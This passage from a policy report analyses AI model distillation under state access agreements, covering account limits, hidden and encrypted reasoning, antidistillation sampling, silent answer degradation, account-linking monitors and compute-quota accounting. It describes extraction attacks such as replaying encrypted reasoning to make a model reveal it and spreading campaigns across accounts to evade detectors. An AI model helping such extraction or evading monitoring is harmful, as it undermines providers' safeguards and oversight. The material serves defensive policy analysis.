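| Alibaba on Claude, May to July | over 151 million | over 3,500 at the peak | 92 | about 470 |
| Moonshot forwarding customers' requests to Claude | almost 300,000 | 5,380 | 10 | about 6 |
| Attempts to extract reasoning from OpenAI's models, 24 and 25 July | 16,000 | over 4,000 | 2 | about 2 |

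The last column assumes that every account lasted for the whole period. Providers were closing accounts as they found them, so the actual request rates while accounts were open were higher than the column shows. Even so, two of the four groups sent fewer requests per account than the ordinary citizen in the example.

To keep up $R$ queries a day under a limit of $L$ per account, a distiller needs

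$$A = \frac{R}{L}$$

accounts. With a limit of 50 a day, Alibaba's 1.6 million daily exchanges would need about 33,000 accounts, not many more than it allegedly had that spring. With a limit of 10 they would need about 164,000. That is a lot of false identities for a company to manage, but a state that had signed an access agreement would have real citizens to lend their names, and 164,000 is about one in 600 of them.

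Among honest users, account limits most restrict those who use agents. Each step of an agent's work can be a separate query, so a limit of 50 would stop a programmer halfway through a task of 100 steps. The provider would have to give firms and universities much higher limits, and a distiller would look for those accounts. The effectiveness of account limits would therefore depend on identity checks for holders of large accounts.

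Limits by type of task can catch a distillation campaign that does not stand out in national totals. According to Anthropic, the signs of distillation are huge volume concentrated in a few areas and highly repetitive prompts. Suppose that one ordinary query in a thousand, or 1 million a day, asks the model to grade something against written criteria. A campaign that sent 1.6 million grading requests in a day would raise that category to 2.6 times its normal level. The provider could cap grading requests without limiting other uses, such as translation. However, the cap would also affect an examination board marking essays, and a distiller could mix in other kinds of request or describe its grading as something else.

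Caps of any kind also restrict distillation less than they seem to. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a distiller's query budget, the number of calls it can make, from its data budget, the number of different questions it has available. A cap limits only the query budget. A developer with more good questions than calls can choose the best ones, and this can make up for much of the lost volume, as with the 1,000 well-chosen examples that nearly matched 59,000.

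### Withheld probabilities and summarised reasoning

Libon and colleagues note that many providers used to return token probabilities through their APIs and have since restricted them because of the risk of extraction. This restriction is the least burdensome for everyone, since most users never look at the probabilities. It deprives the student model of the richest signal available, including the signal that made the very efficient pretraining in the Apertus experiment possible. However, a hospital that used the probabilities to pass the model's least confident answers to a doctor would need another measure of confidence.

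Showing a summary in place of the reasoning trace has greater drawbacks for both sides, and the evidence on how much it protects has shifted recently. Earlier tests measured the student model immediately after distillation, as if its developers would not train it further. Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) argue in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* that a serious developer would then use reinforcement learning, and they found that distillation followed by reinforcement learning beat either method alone.

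The reason is that reinforcement learning can reward a correct attempt only if the student makes one. If the student solves a problem with probability $p$ per attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts is

$$P_k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

With 16 attempts and $p=0.1\%$, the chance of at least one success is 1.6%, so the student almost never gets anything to learn from. With $p=5\%$, the chance is 56%. Distillation only has to raise $p$ enough for the student to succeed sometimes, and reinforcement learning then makes it reliable. A rather poor copy of the teacher's reasoning may be enough to raise $p$ that far.

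Javaheri and colleagues tested this with a 14-billion-parameter teacher whose full traces they could see. They trained one copy of a 3-billion-parameter student on the full traces and another on approximate traces rebuilt from summaries. The second copy did worse after distillation, but after reinforcement learning the two scored essentially the same on the harder mathematics tests. Summaries from Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5 mini gave a similar result. The researchers used only small students and only mathematics, so the result may not hold for the models that large developers train.

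OpenAI has since run its own comparison on cyber skills. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* describes starting from one pretrained student and comparing training on the answers, summaries and tool interactions users normally see with training that also included the exact reasoning. OKDiario's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026) reports that the student given the exact reasoning usually did better at first. After further training, it stayed ahead only at the highest amount of compute tested, and the other student did better with less compute. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks* describes the further training as reinforcement learning and the compute as the budget for running the finished student. OpenAI concludes that protecting reasoning can still limit the transfer of cyberattack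 skills. That seems fair for a developer with enough compute to run its student at length, but OpenAI has an interest in hidden reasoning mattering, and much of the benefit disappeared in its own test.

Hiding the traces therefore makes the student's developers rely more on reinforcement learning, which they run on their own chips. In the worked example, reinforcement learning took 5% of the quota and fine-tuning took 0.2%. A developer aiming for a strong model would use most of that 5% anyway.

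When a model shows only a summary of its reasoning, honest users cannot check the working. The summary may leave out the step where an engineer's calculation went wrong. But Javaheri and colleagues report that summaries also stop a model from exposing passwords it has memorised.

### Locking the reasoning to one account

Hiding the trace works only if distillers can't recover it by other means, and for part of 2026 they could. Providers return a model's reasoning to the customer in encrypted form, and the customer's software sends it back with the next message so that the model can continue from it. OpenAI says that in July operators copied encrypted reasoning from one conversation into another and asked a model to write it out. The Tribune's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities* reports that OpenAI linked the activity to a cluster of more than 15,000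 users, which it had fully disrupted by 28 July. Independent researchers found related weaknesses at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and their attacks no longer worked once the companies had acknowledged their report.

*Preserved thinking* explains that Anthropic's API now checks whether an encrypted block of reasoning comes back with the same instructions, tools and messages that produced it, and returns an error if it doesn't. For Claude Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, the rule covers only accounts created since 31 August 2026, because Anthropic saw the most distillation among new accounts. For Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, it covers all accounts. On some of these models, only the account that created the reasoning, or one linked to it, can use it, so a distiller whose account Anthropic has closed can't reuse its saved transcripts from a new one.

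The student model no longer gets the full traces but still gets the answers and summaries. For honest developers, the main drawback is inconvenience. Many agent programs shorten old messages to save space or add tools mid-session, and both can now cause an error. Developers can choose to have the affected reasoning removed instead, but the model must then work without it and may use many more tokens. Anthropic offers replacements for the most common edits.

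Anthropic automatically links the accounts of one organisation, which makes sense for a company but could be a problem in an access agreement. If the recipient state asked for all its ministries and universities to count as one organisation, its developers could pass reasoning among them, and the lock would stop only users outside that group.

OpenAI made similar changes and reports a large improvement in automated tests with attackers that adapted to the defences. Attempts to recover reasoning from an earlier request succeeded an average of 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra's original safeguards, but only 0.2% of the time against those of GPT-6.2 Astra. For reasoning from the current request, the success rate fell from 22.9% to 0.9%. OpenAI ran these tests itself and built both the defences and the attackers.

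### Anthropic's October 2026 results

*Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026), which Anthropic published on 12 October, makes the fullest claim that restrictions on output work in practice. Anthropic said early evidence suggested that its new methods had cut the data harvested by distillers by around 90 to 99%. According to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*, this reduction is measured by the number of reasoning tokens that distillers extract, which Anthropic put at "10 to 100 times lower than it was before".

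Anthropic attributes the drop to a combination of three measures. It restricted the movement of encrypted reasoning, trained a two-stage classifier (a program that sorts requests) to block extraction attempts, and closed networks of accounts faster. KultureGeek's *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques* reports that the company banned tens of thousands of accounts, some within two hours of an operation's start. Anthropic compares the strength of the system to that of the safeguards that stop Claude from helping to build biological weapons.

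It also says the classifier wrongly blocks fewer than 0.1% of requests. The recipient state in the example sends a billion queries a day, so the classifier could wrongly block up to a million of them daily. If it also caught 90% of a campaign of 1.6 million queries, it would block about 1.4 million distillation queries, and up to about 40% of everything it blocked would come from honest users. The true rate may be well below 0.1%, and Anthropic built the classifier to catch requests for hidden reasoning, which ordinary people seldom make. But a teacher who asks the model to set out every step for a class might still look suspicious.

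Since 24 September, to make repeated probing expensive, Anthropic has charged for some of the queries it blocks, where it believes the filter's error rate is below 0.1%. Suppose an answered query costs 5 cents (5,000 tokens at $10 per million), a blocked one costs the same, and one attempt in a hundred yields a trace. Each trace then costs $5. A thousand would cost $5,000, and the 800,000 samples that DeepSeek used to distil R1 would cost $4 million. This might deter a small company but is unlikely to deter a state. An innocent customer charged for a refusal could reasonably object, and an access agreement with a guaranteed volume would have to specify whether refused queries count towards it.

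The defences cost Anthropic money too. The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* reports that the company turned away significant revenue and trillions of tokens of traffic. At $10 per million tokens, a trillion tokens is worth $10 million. Giving up this revenue is some evidence that Anthropic takes the problem seriously, although much of the traffic came through stolen cards and keys and might never have brought in any money.

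No outsider has verified these results, and Anthropic calls the evidence early. The company's measure counts only the extraction it can see on its own platform, so an undetected method or a distiller's move to another provider would look like success. The measure also counts only reasoning tokens, whereas Javaheri and colleagues' experiments suggest that answers and summaries may work nearly as well for training student models, so a 99% fall in extracted reasoning need not mean a similar fall in what those models learn.

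The remaining 1% could also be enough. If one in a hundred of Alibaba's 1.6 million daily exchanges still produced a full trace, the company would collect 16,000 traces a day and reach DeepSeek's 800,000 in 50 days. OpenAI expects attempts to become more sophisticated as models improve, so neither company's figures are a reliable guide to next year.

### Weaker models and refused subjects

The provider could also withhold its best model and offer the recipient one that is older, smaller or closed to certain subjects. OpenAI did something like the last of these with GPT-6 Astra, reserving its strongest cyber tools for a limited group while preparing a version for everyone else. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that Astra's safeguards may mistakenly flag legitimate activity and slow or stop tasks, including some unrelated to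 cybersecurity.

Refusing all queries on a subject probably protects that subject from distillation better than any other restriction on answers. Javaheri and colleagues mention a reported case in which Claude Fable 5's refusal of cybersecurity queries foiled a rival's attempt to improve its own model's cyber skills. The student model gets no examples in the refused subject to train on, whatever its developers do afterwards. It may still improve there through general reasoning learned from other subjects, as Anthropic argues. Honest users lose a lot, but only in that subject, and the loss falls on people such as security staff at a bank.

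Offering a model that is weaker in all subjects is a poor trade. A student can't copy skills that the teacher lacks, but because of the capacity gap, a small student may learn more from a middling teacher than from the best one. Honest users lose the full difference in ability between the two models on every task. If the model on offer is no better than an open-weight model the recipient can download, the recipient has given up chips for nothing.

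### Text that trains badly

Another approach leaves the answer readable but chooses its words so that a model trained on them learns badly. The best-known method is *Antidistillation Sampling* (2025). Instead of drawing the next token $y$ from the teacher's own probabilities $p(y)$, it draws from

$$\tilde p(y) \propto p(y)^{1/\tau}\, e^{\lambda\,\Delta(y)}$$

where $\tau$ is the sampling temperature and $\Delta(y)$ estimates how much a student's error on some chosen task would rise if it trained on that token. The provider can't see the real student, so it calculates $\Delta$ with a stand-in model. The number $\lambda$ sets the strength, and at $\lambda=0$ the teacher writes normally.

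If $\lambda\Delta$ is 0, 1 and 0.5 for the three tokens, the earlier probabilities of 68%, 21% and 11% at $\tau=1$ become 47%, 40% and 13%. The teacher then picks its second choice almost as often as its first, and the same happens at every step. These substitutions damage both the student and the answer.

Libon and colleagues report that the method cut the student's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school-level mathematics problems, by about 40% when the teacher's accuracy fell by about 20%. When they then gave the distiller slightly more realistic abilities, simple cleaning of the collected text, with no further queries, raised the student's accuracy well above the level first reported. This fits Allouah and colleagues' finding that students recover much of the loss by concentrating on the most useful examples.

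Reinforcement learning weakens the method further. Javaheri and colleagues tested it at three strengths, which cut the teacher's accuracy by 10%, 30% and 86%. After reinforcement learning, students trained on the first two did almost as well as one trained on unaltered text, and better than one trained without distillation. Only the strongest setting did lasting harm to the student, but it also made the teacher useless. Javaheri and colleagues think even a 10% loss would probably be too much for a provider to accept. Their teacher and student were tiny, but unless larger models give different results, the method seems to harm the teacher too much to justify the protection it gives.

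### Silent degradation

A provider could avoid affecting most users by altering only the answers it sends to suspected distillers. It would do this without telling them, because a distiller who gets an error message opens another account, while one who gets subtly worse answers may train on them. In February Anthropic said it was developing safeguards to make Claude's output less useful for illicit distillation without making it worse for legitimate customers. Libon and colleagues describe two such safeguards, which were revealed when the source code of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, leaked. One summarised the model's reasoning between actions, and the other quietly added invented tool definitions to some sessions.

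In June 2026 Anthropic reportedly faced a more serious allegation, that it had silently degraded some answers from Claude Fable 5. Outsiders would find such an allegation hard to confirm or refute. If a provider lowered accuracy from 90% to 81% for everyone in one country, investigators could send about 240 questions with known answers from both that country and one with normal service, and they would detect the difference four times out of five. But if the provider lowered accuracy only for accounts that its software had flagged, investigators using unflagged accounts would not detect the change. The provider's own records would be the best evidence.

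Even the possibility of secretly degraded answers would do damage under an access agreement. If a classifier misjudged a hospital's account, the hospital would receive worse medical answers without knowing it, whereas after an open refusal it would at least know to look elsewhere. The recipient could also suspect cheating after any drop in quality, even an accidental one, and the provider could not easily prove otherwise.

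### What restrictions take from the bargain

Javaheri and colleagues give the example of a mathematical proof, which a researcher may want for a paper and a distiller may want as training data. Leaving out steps hurts both. Most restrictions on answers also hurt legitimate users as well as distillers, though some affect the recipient more than others. Withholding probabilities and locking reasoning to an account don't change ordinary answers. Someone who wants a contract translated won't notice any of these restrictions, but low account limits and refused subjects prevent uses that a government probably had in mind when it signed, such as agents for its software firms and help for its laboratories.

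The loss also increases demand on the recipient's own chips. If restrictions moved a tenth of the use in the earlier serving example back to domestic machines, serving it would take 3.7% of the recipient's quota, many times what fine-tuning on saved answers takes. The recipient would also have a good reason to build strong domestic models in the restricted subjects, which are the ones the provider was most worried about.

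Competition ordinarily restrains how far a company can go with these limits. Javaheri and colleagues expect users to prefer a better model with weaker defences over a well-defended one that is harder to use. A recipient state that has already given up its chips can't switch so easily, so the provider has less to lose by adding restrictions after the agreement is signed. A careful negotiator would therefore value the offer by the service the provider is bound to maintain, which may be well below what its companies sell at signing.

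## Monitoring who uses the access and for what

A provider that could identify distillers could act against them without restricting answers for honest users. Providers already do this against covert campaigns, with some success. Under a model-access offer, they would lose some of their best clues, and the recipient would have good reasons to object to their collecting the rest.

### What one account gives away

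A single query provides almost no evidence of distillation. In its February 2026 disclosure, Anthropic gave an approximate version of a prompt from one campaign, which told the model to act as an expert data analyst and support its conclusions with real data and complete reasoning. A consultant might write the same prompt for ordinary work. Anthropic recognised distillation only because variations of the prompt arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all targeting the same narrow skill.

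A single account's request volume may not reveal distillation. *Inference-Layer Security* (2026) compares a distilling account, which sends about 132 requests a day, with a heavy ordinary user, who sends about 125. Timing and wording are more useful. The distiller sends a request roughly every 3 seconds, while the ordinary user sends one roughly every 12 seconds, with much more variation. The distiller's prompts also resemble each other more closely. These figures are the paper's settings for two typical accounts, not measurements of real customers.

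According to Help Net Security, US agencies advise companies to look for accounts that run day and night, new subscriptions that reach their usage limit immediately, and sudden changes in identifying details. They also recommend looking more closely at individual subscriptions with as much traffic as a large company. Each sign can have an innocent explanation. For example, a factory that uses an agent to watch its machines overnight would show the first sign.

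### Linking accounts together

Anthropic linked DeepSeek's accounts through identical usage patterns, shared payment methods and coordinated timing. In *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, independent researcher Khilar (2026) studied what a provider could learn if distillers hid every link except the queries. Khilar planted simulated campaigns of 50 accounts in a public collection of real chatbot conversations, with each account sending about as many queries as a typical user. Checking accounts one at a time caught almost none of the campaigns. A monitor that looked for groups of accounts with unusually similar interests caught the simplest campaigns in 86% to 100% of weeks, with false alarms in about 2%. Nearly all the accounts it flagged belonged to the campaign, but it flagged only 12% to 31% of the campaign's accounts.

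The timing of requests can help to find the others. Suppose ten programs share fifty accounts, and each program waits for an answer before sending its next query from another account. No more than ten accounts are ever busy at once, and the number stays fairly steady. Fifty unconnected people would produce much larger swings. A second preprint, Khilar (2026), in *Fingerprinting the Dispatchers behind Distributed Model Extraction*, measures the difference with the ratio

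$$R = \frac{\operatorname{Var}(N)}{\sum_i \operatorname{Var}(X_i)}$$

where $X_i$ is the number of requests that account $i$ has in progress and $N$ is the total for the group. For unconnected accounts, $R$ is about 1. If each of the ten programs spends three quarters of its time waiting for answers and picks accounts at random, $R$ falls to about 0.25. The provider needs only the start and end time of each request to calculate this.

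Khilar then gave the method a fifth of a simulated campaign's accounts and had it rank all other accounts by how closely their timing matched. The background was real traffic on a public AI service, with between 1,611 and 3,069 active accounts. For several common kinds of software, a campaign account outranked an ordinary one at least 94% of the time after 20 minutes of data. The ranking is less precise in a larger population. At 94%, about 180 of 3,000 ordinary accounts would rank above a typical campaign account, and in a population of a million, about 60,000 would. Khilar also found ways of running a campaign that leave no trace in the timing, although some of them slow the distiller down.

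### Innocent groups that look like campaigns

Ordinary users also act in groups. Hundreds of students ask about the same problems before a homework deadline, and a company may send near-identical prompts from several accounts. In Khilar's query study, honest groups that ran a standard mathematics test through the model from three or ten accounts set off the monitor in about 80% of weeks, as often as distillation did.

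Khilar gives a limit that applies to any monitor of this kind. If an innocent group that behaves exactly like the campaign appears in a fraction $\pi$ of weeks, and the provider accepts false alarms in a fraction $\alpha$ of weeks, then

$$\text{chance of detection} \le \frac{\alpha}{\pi}$$

If the provider accepts a false alarm rate of $\alpha=1\%$ per week, and legitimate work that looks like a distillation campaign occurs one week in five, it can catch a real campaign in at most 5% of weeks. If such work occurs every week, the limit is 1%. In a country of 100 million people, examination boards, testing laboratories and universities would probably be doing such work all the time.

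Campaigns are also harder to detect among a larger number of accounts. In the main tests, campaign accounts made up at least 14% of the accounts the monitor examined. When the share was 2.5% or lower, Khilar found no detector that caught campaigns reliably while keeping false alarms rare. The 3,500 accounts that Alibaba allegedly used at its peak would be 0.0035% of 100 million accounts. To raise that share to 2.5%, the provider would have to narrow its search to 140,000 accounts, for example by examining software firms separately.

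Alarms based on timing have the same problem. In each of the three hours of real traffic Khilar examined, one group of 12 to 56 accounts took turns as a campaign's accounts might. Outsiders can't tell whether these groups were honest. If there were ten honest groups for every campaign, only about one alarm in eleven would be right. Khilar recommends using timing to extend an alarm that already points to distillation, not to ban accounts automatically.

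Monitoring may reduce the value of distillation even when it catches nobody. In the query study, the campaigns that escaped every detector improved a small student model's school mathematics by at most 42% as much as the most easily detected campaign did. To avoid notice, a distiller had to send queries that were less useful for training. The result comes from one tiny student model and one subject, so it may not hold at the scale of a national programme.

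### How treaty access would change the signals

Much of the work in monitoring a covert campaign is finding out who is behind the accounts. In February 2026, OpenAI told a House committee that Chinese developers were using third-party routers and unauthorised resellers, according to Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*. These intermediaries mix many customers' requests. Anthropic found one proxy network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation queries with unrelated ones. SCSP, a Washington think tank, cautions in *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* that using such a relay does not prove that a customer is distilling.

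Under a model-access offer, the provider would know from the start which ministry, firm or university held each account. If a university's engineering department suddenly sent a million grading requests, the provider could ask the university why. Anthropic already demands proof of identity from accounts that show signs of resale or of operating from countries it doesn't serve, and it bans those that don't provide it. An agreement could require such checks for every large account.

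The recipient's government would probably issue or confirm users' identities, which weakens identity checks. If the government itself wanted the training data, every account would pass. Several other signals would also be less informative.

| Signal | Covert commercial use | Access under an agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Location | A hidden or forbidden country is suspicious | The country is known and allowed |
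| Payment | One card on many accounts links them | A ministry may pay for thousands of users |
| Identity | Often false or stolen | Genuine, but confirmed by the recipient |
| Coordinated timing | Suggests that one program runs many accounts | A shared national gateway can look the same |
| Repeated prompts on a narrow skill | A strong sign when accounts look unrelated | Still useful, but honest testing looks similar |

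Monitoring would suffer most if all the recipient's queries reached the provider through a state-run gateway. The recipient might want a gateway for ordinary reasons, such as dividing up the guaranteed volume or removing citizens' names, but the provider would see only a single, very large customer. The NSA, CISA and FBI already complain that some commercial aggregators automatically obscure details about users, and a national gateway could do the same with the provider's consent.

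A gateway that could read the traffic could also store every answer. If users sent a billion queries a day and only one in a thousand were a hard problem suitable for training, the government would collect a million useful examples daily. Monitoring queries would not detect this, because nobody would need to send a suspicious one. The provider could require encryption that only the user and the model's host can undo, so that the gateway could only count requests. This would prevent copying at the gateway, but the applications on users' computers would still hold the conversations.

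Logs bought on the open market present the same difficulty. Some proxy services save their customers' conversations and sell them, often without the customers' knowledge. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) considers this route much harder to stop because legitimate users wrote the queries. The provider can look for unauthorised resale, but it can't see who buys a log that has left its platform. A state with an access agreement would have millions of such conversations within its borders and could require domestic companies to hand them over. To discover that, the provider would need some check outside its own systems, such as inspections of training data.

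### Who could do the monitoring

The provider is best placed to detect distillation. It sees the text and timing of every query, and who sent it unless a gateway hides the users. It can compare the recipient's traffic with that of customers elsewhere and act within hours. But it competes with the recipient's developers, its own government may want what it learns, and it may be reluctant to accuse a customer that pays for a billion queries a day.

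A joint body with staff from both states would be easier for the recipient to accept. Belfield proposes an International AI Agency that would promote access and benefit-sharing, develop safeguards and monitor compliance. Such a body might receive the provider's alerts, with a sample of the queries behind each one, and hear the accused organisation's explanation. This process would be slower. At Alibaba's average rate, a distiller could collect another 22 million exchanges during a two-week review, so the provider would need the power to suspend accounts in the meantime.

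Belfield also describes usage reports for finding undeclared training runs. They show an auditor whether a chip is busy but not the content of its work. These reports would not reveal distillation, because the provider's chips do the same kind of work whether the user is translating a contract or collecting training data.

A neutral host, such as a company in a third country, could run the model itself. It would see all the recipient's queries, while the provider would see only totals and confirmed cases. The recipient's secrets would be safe from the provider as long as the host resisted pressure from the provider's government. However, the provider would have to trust the host with its weights. The host would also know less about distillation than a company that has fought it for years, and it would see only one country's traffic, though the provider could share examples of campaigns from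 elsewhere.

### The recipient's objection

The recipient would be sending its officials' drafts, its engineers' problems and its patients' symptoms to a company in a rival state. Anthropic's September 2026 report shows how much a provider can learn from such requests. Moonshot and DeepSeek had secretly forwarded customers' requests to Claude, and Anthropic read some of them. One user, whom Anthropic judged likely to be affiliated with the Chinese military, had submitted camera footage tracking a single person. Other requests came from engineers building a case-management system for a city's police. An employee of a Chinese technology company had sent the specifications and objectives of its flagship AI programme.

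Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions and found roughly 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. It had good reason to search, because it was looking for dangerous biology. One case involved an attempt to make a virus more transmissible, and Anthropic shared its findings on that case with government authorities. It argues that such early insight allows policy action and, in extreme cases, law enforcement. A government considering an access offer would reasonably conclude that the provider's government might learn about its scientists' work.

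The provider could keep only metadata, such as the account, time, length and cost of each request, and delete the text. Checks on timing and volume would still work. But the provider could no longer see repeated prompts or a concentration on narrow skills, which distinguish a distiller from a busy translation agency. It also couldn't search old traffic for newly discovered methods of extraction. Anthropic reports that a platform serving researchers in countries where Claude is unavailable hid the content of their requests by using a service that keeps no data. Anthropic concluded that safe access to advanced biology requires some retained data and information about users' institutions. Metadata can also be sensitive, since a surge of queries from a defence ministry at night might reveal a crisis.

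Under automated screening, a program would read every query but save only the suspicious ones, so no employee would see the rest. This would preserve much more of the provider's ability to detect campaigns. But a campaign can be detected only by looking across many queries, so the program would have to store some information about each one. Khilar's query monitor reduces an account's queries to a numerical summary of their topics. Such a summary could still reveal that a laboratory had spent the month asking about one virus. Staff would also have to read the flagged queries, some of which would come from honest users. The recipient would have to trust that the program did only what the provider claimed, although a joint body could inspect its code.

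The third reply is to host the model inside the recipient state, where inspectors could examine the logs but not take them away. As with Belfield's licensed hosts, the queries would never reach the provider, so it could no longer close accounts within hours or compare traffic between countries. The inspectors would depend on records that the host could alter or leave incomplete. Local hosting would also put the weights within the recipient's reach, and a state that copied them would not need to distil the model. A cautious provider would probably allow this only for an older model.

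Automated screening, with a joint body reading the flagged queries, looks like the best compromise for ordinary use. It would keep most of the useful signals and limit how many of the recipient's conversations people in the provider state could read. Ministries that handle secrets would probably still use domestic models, and the compute for that work would count against the recipient's quota.

### Sharing indicators between companies

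A distiller that splits its queries evenly among four providers shows each provider only a quarter of them. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reports, citing people familiar with the matter, that the three companies share information through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body they founded with Microsoft in 2023. The companies have a strong commercial reason to cooperate. The Decoder's *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google team up against unauthorized Chinese model copying* reports a US government estimate that distillation costs American laboratories billions of dollars a year in lost revenue.

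Anthropic says it also shares technical indicators with cloud companies and the authorities. An indicator might be a network address, a payment detail or a prompt that recurs across accounts. The US agencies want model providers, cloud platforms and aggregators to compare such records, because the companies they accuse deliberately spread their work across all three. A cloud company might see that one customer rents the servers behind hundreds of accounts, something the model provider can't see.

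Sharing warnings between providers could compromise privacy and spread mistakes. A country may have signed an access agreement that lets one company process its citizens' queries, and sharing would pass details of those queries to that company's competitors and its government. If one provider wrongly flagged a university and the others acted on the warning, the university could lose access to every leading model at once. Sharing only prompt templates and network addresses, without conversations or names, would avoid much of the privacy problem. Providers could also require one another to check their own evidence before acting on a warning.

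Cooperation also doesn't cover companies outside the group. Meta, whose models Moonshot has reportedly distilled, is not among the three companies Bloomberg names.

### What follows an alarm

To counter covert campaigns, Anthropic tries to attribute accounts to an organisation before closing them, so that it can remove them all at once. But distillers still come back after bans. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 Alibaba accounts, the traffic quickly moved to a second pool. The operator of the research platform regained access within days of a ban in May 2026.

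A ministry that loses its accounts can't easily return under a new identity, so the provider could respond to suspicious use in stages. It might begin with a warning and a request for an explanation, which would settle most honest cases, such as an examination board that had started using the model to mark essays. If the explanation were unconvincing, the provider could suspend the accounts involved, then the whole institution's access, and finally the state's.

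Broader penalties would harm more people who had done nothing wrong, so they should require stronger evidence. Suspending a health ministry over one team's training project could cut off its hospitals, and suspending the whole state would remove the service it had received for accepting fewer chips. Matching timing might justify asking an account holder about it, but suspending a ministry should require proof that someone collected answers for training and that the ministry ordered or tolerated it.

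Providers will be reluctant to disclose their proof of distillation, because the details would teach distillers what to avoid. But the recipient would be unlikely to accept the suspension of a ministry's access based on evidence it could not see. A joint body could examine the evidence in confidence and publish only its finding. The US agencies recommend altering the answers sent to suspected distillers or moving them to a weaker model, without telling them. Doing this to a treaty partner would deny it the warning and the chance to explain.

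No penalty recovers the answers already collected, so the provider gains most from catching a distillation campaign early, when the evidence is weakest. Whether the threat of suspension would deter a state depends on how much it still expects to gain from access.

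## Counting distillation under the quota and checking compliance

The provider applies query limits and monitoring. The signatories could also count distillation against the recipient's quota, but they would have to decide how much compute to attribute to a distilled model. In the worked example, the recipient's developers used $6\times10^{24}$ FLOP to pretrain a student and $2.3\times10^{23}$ to fine-tune it on 150 million of the teacher's answers. The provider's chips used another $7.5\times10^{23}$ to generate those answers. Suppose training the teacher took $10^{27}$ FLOP. The table shows how much of the recipient's annual quota of $10^{26}$ FLOP the student would use under four counting rules.

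| What counts towards the quota | Recipient pretrains the student | Recipient starts from a downloaded model |
|---|---|---|
| Only the student's own training | 6.2% | 0.2% |
| The student's training and the writing of the answers | 7.0% | 1.0% |
| Both of these and a proportional share of the teacher's training | 7.1% | 1.1% |
| Both of these and all of the teacher's training | about 1,000% | about 1,000% |

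Under the proportional-share rule, the recipient's $7.5\times10^{11}$ tokens account for 0.0075% of the teacher's training compute, assuming the teacher generates $10^{16}$ tokens over its lifetime. Distillation uses almost none of the recipient's quota under three of the rules and is impossible under the other. The signatories could also cap post-training separately, or ignore compute and test the finished model.

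### The compute behind the answers

If only the student's own training counts toward the quota, the recipient's developers have all the figures and can report them without anyone's help, but distillation uses a negligible share of the quota.

The European Commission (2025) faced a similar question in its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*, because the EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of models trained with more than $10^{25}$ FLOP. As a general rule, the Commission wants developers to count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities. If they train on synthetic data that is not public, they should include the compute used to generate it, including any samples they discarded. In the Commission's example, a developer who generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10 counts the compute for all 100. By that rule, Muennighoff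 and colleagues would have counted the compute for all 59,029 of Gemini's answers, although they needed only 1,000.

The Commission doesn't count the compute used to generate synthetic data that anyone can obtain, since developers may not be able to tell such data from other public text. This exemption is sensible for a European company that has collected text from the web, but it would leave a gap in a quota. A recipient could post its collected answers online, and the compute used to generate them would no longer count. Other states could then use the answers too, but a government that mainly wanted to catch up with the provider might not mind.

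The Commission treats downloaded models more strictly, counting the compute that trained the existing weights when developers start from them. Under a quota with the same rule, the count for a recipient that starts from a downloaded model would be 7.0% instead of 1.0%, assuming that the download took as much compute as the student in the example. However, the EU threshold applies to one model, whereas a quota applies to a state's chips over a year. Counting work that someone else's chips did years ago would turn the quota into a limit on which models a state may possess, and negotiators would have to agree to that openly.

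Measurement error is a more basic problem. The Commission accepts estimates with an error margin of 30%. For a student model trained with $6.2\times10^{24}$ FLOP, that margin is about eight times the compute used to fine-tune it on the teacher's answers. A recipient could omit the whole distillation run from its report and stay within the permitted error. Definitions of an operation also vary. The Commission counts all operations equally, whatever their numerical precision, while the draft treaty discussed below would count a 32-bit operation as two 16-bit ones.

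The recipient also can't work out the charge for the answers without knowing the teacher's size, which companies usually keep secret. The provider could publish a standard rate, such as $10^{12}$ FLOP per token, the amount a teacher with 500 billion active parameters would use. But applying that rate to every query would make the access offer worthless. In the earlier serving example, 50 million people using a model of the teacher's size for a year would use 365% of the recipient's quota. The charge has to apply only to answers that end up in training data, so someone has to identify those answers.

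### The teacher's own training

*Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2023) proposes a much stricter count, in which a distilled model's training compute also includes the compute used to train the larger model that supplied its data. Aguirre wants to halt training above a fixed limit, and gives $10^{27}$ FLOP as an example. The rule makes sense for that purpose, because without it a developer could train one model right up to the limit and use it to produce better ones that each appear to have used very little compute.

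The rule would work badly in a quota, since a recipient that trained on a single answer would have as much compute counted against it as one that trained on 150 million. Any model pretrained on web text has probably learned from some AI-written answers, so the recipient would be in breach from the start. The Commission took the opposite approach, telling developers that they need not count the compute used to train the parent model in distillation.

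A proportional share avoids both problems but amounts to almost nothing, because a popular model generates so many tokens that each one accounts for very little of its training compute. The signatories could instead pick a percentage. Counting 1% of the teacher's training compute would use 10% of the recipient's quota, and counting 10% would use all of it. No technical reason favours a particular figure, so the signatories would have to negotiate it.

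A better-founded rule would count the answers by how much they improved the student. If they had the same effect as tripling its training compute, the agreement would count three times the compute it actually used, or about 19% of the quota. This is probably the fairest counting rule in principle, but nobody has measured how much compute the answers are equivalent to.

### New York's distillation clause

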